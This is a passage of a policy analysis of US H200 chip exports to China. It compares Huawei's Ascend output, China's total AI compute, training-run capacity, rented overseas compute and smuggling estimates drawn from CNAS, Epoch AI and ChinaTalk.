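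Huawei competes best in networking. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts Huawei's 384-chip system at 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost double the rate of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, although each Ascend chip has about a third of a Blackwell's performance. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so a large H200 cluster relies much more on the slower network between servers.

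Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips in late 2026. That is over 100 times as many chips as in Nvidia's rack, but the two networks work differently. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed simultaneously. Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so messages between distant chips pass through several shared layers, where they may have to wait. Huawei's advertised link speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, but the data may reach the other end at a much lower rate. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to compare the two networks.

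Such a system works best when software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips, and software is Huawei's main weakness. Epoch AI describes Huawei's programming platform, CANN, as years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Software can matter more than a generation of hardware. In one test that Epoch AI cites, changing only the inference software on a Blackwell rack raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. A Chinese developer with well-tuned software could therefore get more output from an Ascend than a developer with poorly tuned software gets from an H200. The shortage of Nvidia chips gives developers a reason to tune their software, and Huawei can use what they learn to improve its CANN software.

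So far, improvements in Chinese chips have helped more with inference than with training. In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips made up more than half of China's market, but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

### Forecasts around the January decision

Most forecasters agreed that the effect would depend on volume. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote in December that the main question was whether the US sold China a few hundred thousand chips like the H200 or several million. It pointed out that developers need computing power for research and serving customers as well as training. OpenAI used most of its 2024 computing power for research.

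The Institute for Progress (IFP) compared how much computing power the US and China would get from AI chips produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, it expected the US to get 21 to 49 times as much as China. The range is wide because Blackwell chips have a larger performance advantage if developers use 4-bit numbers. With unrestricted H200 exports, the American advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The lowest figure requires very high Chinese demand and little use of 4-bit numbers.

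Epoch AI, in a later estimate, expects Nvidia's 2026 chips to total 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times Huawei's output. This ratio compares two companies rather than two countries, so it is only a rough check on IFP's first range, but it is near the low end. Adding 890,000 H200s to Huawei's side, the most that CNAS thought the cap would allow with AMD's chips included, would reduce the ratio to 13. The January rule was never likely to result in unrestricted exports, so IFP's second range is best read as an argument for having a cap.

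McGuire estimated that a million H200s would raise the computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying only on Chinese chips. This implies he expected China to make the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s. Adding a million H100s would double the increase.

Saif Khan, a technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, said the rule would allow about two million chips like the H200, according to *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions*. That is over twice CNAS's estimate, which counted only the H200 and the MI325X. When CNAS included all qualifying chips, it got the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. Most of the disagreement was therefore about which chips BIS would license.

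The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered a larger sale, of three million H200s. It forecast that a year of China's own chip production would not provide as much computing power until 2028 or 2029.

### Where the figure of 900,000 chips comes from

The most widely repeated forecast was that the rule would let China buy about 900,000 H200s, twice what its own factories would make in 2026. CNAS published it in an analysis on January 16, the day after the rule took effect.

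CNAS had to infer both the number of H200s sold and the American share. Epoch AI had estimated that Nvidia sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and CNAS judged that two million were H200s, since that chip reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024. It took the 85% US share from the location of the world's AI supercomputers in early 2025. With AMD's MI325Xs worth another 97,000 H200s, the cap comes to:

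(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 85% ÷ 2 = about 890,000

CNAS estimated China's output by averaging two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Bloomberg reported 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 910Ds, a planned stronger chip. If a 910C counts as about 0.76 H200s and a 910D as one, the forecasts equal roughly 230,000 and 560,000 H200s. CNAS's average was 390,000.

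The "twice China's output" comparison therefore uses the midpoint of two forecasts that differ by more than a factor of two. 890,000 chips would be nearly four times China's output under SemiAnalysis's forecast and 1.6 times under Bloomberg's. CNAS warned that its estimate was uncertain and that production could be much higher if China solved its memory problem.

Other publications repeated the number without these details. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* put the total at 890,000 chips, based on US sales of just under two million "last year". But CNAS had counted all sales since the H200's launch, and American purchases in 2025 alone were much lower. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by a data center contractor, rounded the total up to 900,000 and compared it with China's "entire domestic AI chip production capacity". But CNAS had estimated expected production,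 which a memory shortage can hold well below the capacity of the processor factories.

### Huawei's output and its memory shortage

Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the same number as Huawei's own expectation. The estimate consists of 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 older 910Cs:

- 1,070,000 × 0.505 = about 540,000 H100-equivalents
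- 430,000 × 0.78 = about 335,000 H100-equivalents

The total is about 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's output and well below the "few million" 910Cs that White House officials expected when Trump approved the H200. The officials seem to have greatly overestimated Huawei's output, and therefore the strength of the argument that refusing to sell the H200 would deny China little.

But the critics underestimated Huawei. Its 880,000 H100-equivalents are more than double CNAS's estimate for all of China. The number of H200s that CNAS thought the cap would allow is therefore about equal to Huawei's output alone, and less than China's total. McGuire's 250% increase would be about 114% with the new estimate.

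Huawei exceeded the earlier forecasts partly by using less high-bandwidth memory. Half of its 2026 chips are 950PRs, and Epoch AI thinks these use a type of memory that the Chinese company CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 910Cs use high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the US restricted its sale in December 2024, or smuggled in later. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain high-bandwidth memory made in China.

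Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will increase the silicon wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even then, Huawei could make only about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That makes the Council on Foreign Relations' forecast for three million H200s look reasonable, although Huawei could make more chips with slower or smuggled memory.

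The memory shortage makes the H200 more valuable to China than its speed suggests, because each one arrives with 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory:

- 600,000 H200s × 141 GB = about 85 million GB
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs × 96 GB = about 23 million GB

The stockpile in Hong Kong thus holds nearly four times as much high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's 2026 chips will get from Chinese factories.

### China's total stock

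ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total. The estimate excludes any H200s bought under the new policy.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
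| Legally imported chips | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging because the two writers compared results only after finishing, but both methods depend on such large guesses that it may be partly luck.

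Other evidence supports the estimate of about 1.8 million for the part of the total inside China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the computing power sold since 2022 at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s.

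For scale, Google alone holds about five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Huawei's 2026 production would raise China's total to about 3.7 million by the end of the year, not counting other Chinese chipmakers or any increase in rentals and smuggling. The RTX Pro 5500 cards that Nvidia may deliver to Chinese customers would add at most about 180,000, assuming buyers got all 600,000 cards in the higher estimate.

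### Training a model on H200s

The total computing power used to train a model is usually given as a number of operations, and 10^26, or 100 trillion trillion, is a useful benchmark. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less than that, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out.

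An H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips, so a developer might achieve 40% of the peak. For one company with the reported limit of 75,000 chips:

- operations per second: 75,000 × 989 trillion × 40% = about 3 × 10^19
- time for 10^26 operations: about 3.4 million seconds, or 39 days

A company with 10,000 H200s, the number that ByteDance and Tencent had each reportedly received by August, would need about 290 days to reach the benchmark. Few developers would spend that long on one model, since competitors would release better ones in the meantime. In a more realistic two months, the same chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the benchmark.

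The next table extends the calculation to all of China. It assumes that five companies each receive 10,000 chips, and uses CNAS's estimate for the cap. The last column compares the chips with a Chinese stock of 3.7 million H100-equivalents.

| Case | H200-equivalents | Runs of 10^26 operations per year | Addition to China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered by November | 50,000 | 6 | 1% |
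| Hong Kong stockpile released | 600,000 | 75 | 16% |
| Full 50% cap | 890,000 | 111 | 24% |

Beijing's restrictions have therefore mattered far more than the exact size of the American cap. Releasing the stockpile would raise the H200s' contribution to 12 times what current deliveries provide, and then reaching the full cap would increase it by about half.

The number of runs measures capacity. It is not a forecast of how many models Chinese developers would release, because the chips would be split among different companies and many would be used for experiments. Some developers could also train in 8-bit arithmetic, which would nearly halve the training time at the same utilization.

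One buyer's 75,000 H200s would still make a very large data center by Chinese standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, and its computers need 170 megawatts. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 75,000 H200s would have nearly the same rated speed but need under 100 megawatts. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of the Huawei site.

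Kaplan's statement gives some support to Huang's claim in April that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power. China already has enough chips for many training runs of 10^26 operations, so the H200's main effect would be to let more companies attempt one, test more ideas beforehand, and serve more users afterwards. A Chinese company may need more operations than Anthropic to train an equally good model if its methods are less efficient.

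### Computing power rented abroad

The largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate is computing power that Chinese companies rent outside China. They need a US license to buy advanced chips even for their own sites abroad, but a data center in Malaysia with a different owner could buy Blackwells and rent them to ByteDance, generally without breaking US rules. Chinese companies could therefore use better chips abroad than they could legally own at home.

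ChinaTalk's median estimate of about a million H100-equivalents is very uncertain because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million. The upper figure is what American cloud companies might have left after meeting the needs of American AI developers, so it is a limit on what China could rent and probably far above what it actually rents.

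The delay in sending data between countries seems unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk thought it might. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with others in the same building, and a fraction of a second's delay in sending progress reports to an engineer in Beijing matters little. A reader made the same objection to ChinaTalk's argument and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

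An H200 in China matters less to a company that already rents Blackwells. But the company can use it with data that Chinese law keeps in the country, and Washington can't cut off access to it by changing the rules for foreign data centers.

The second advantage became much more important on November 19, when BIS restricted these rentals. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the new rule also added license requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion is high. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that some data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused related loans. It also says that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

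If the rule eventually cut off all the rented computing power in ChinaTalk's median estimate, Chinese companies would lose about a million H100-equivalents. Releasing the Hong Kong stockpile would replace almost 60% of that. Beijing would then have a stronger reason to let the H200s in, and Washington's export licenses would partly offset the rule.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is slightly larger than the stockpile in Hong Kong.

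Epoch AI estimated the total computing power smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from the Super Micro case. Adjusting for chips that may never have reached China and for undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each seemed to handle, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

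The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%, and the documented cases can't show which is right. Epoch AI's estimate is fairly close to ChinaTalk's 452,000, but both draw on earlier work by CNAS, so they are not fully independent.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Servers without restricted chips could account for some of the difference.

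The trade seems to have grown in 2026. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in public trade data for the year. They inferred that many contained AI servers because the average unit cost $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server. That $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Super Micro case, though chip prices have risen since then and some of the servers may have been legal.

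They also say that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That much power could run about 1.2 million H200s at 1.3 kilowatts each. The estimate relies partly on private data, but if it is right, smuggling has given China twice as many chips as the Hong Kong stockpile holds.

Confirmed purchases are often much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. A few dozen chips add almost nothing to China's total computing power, but they can be enough for a specific military research project. This supports Kratsios's point that China already had chips for such work.

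Smuggled chips are harder to use together than licensed ones because they often arrive in small lots and Nvidia won't repair them. But Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are better than anything BIS has licensed. A large company that wants one big, reliable cluster would probably prefer the H200, while a smaller buyer might choose a smuggled Blackwell.

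Rhodium Group modeled what would happen if Washington restricted all three routes by enforcing limits on overseas rentals, stopping smuggling and canceling H200 licenses. In 2027, the installed computing power in the United States would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. By 2030 the ratio could range from five, if China succeeded in expanding its own chip production, to 17 if it did not. Because the scenario combines the three measures, it doesn't show how much canceling the H200 licenses would achieve alone. At the current rate of deliveries, canceling them would achieve very little unless Beijing was about to let the stockpile in.
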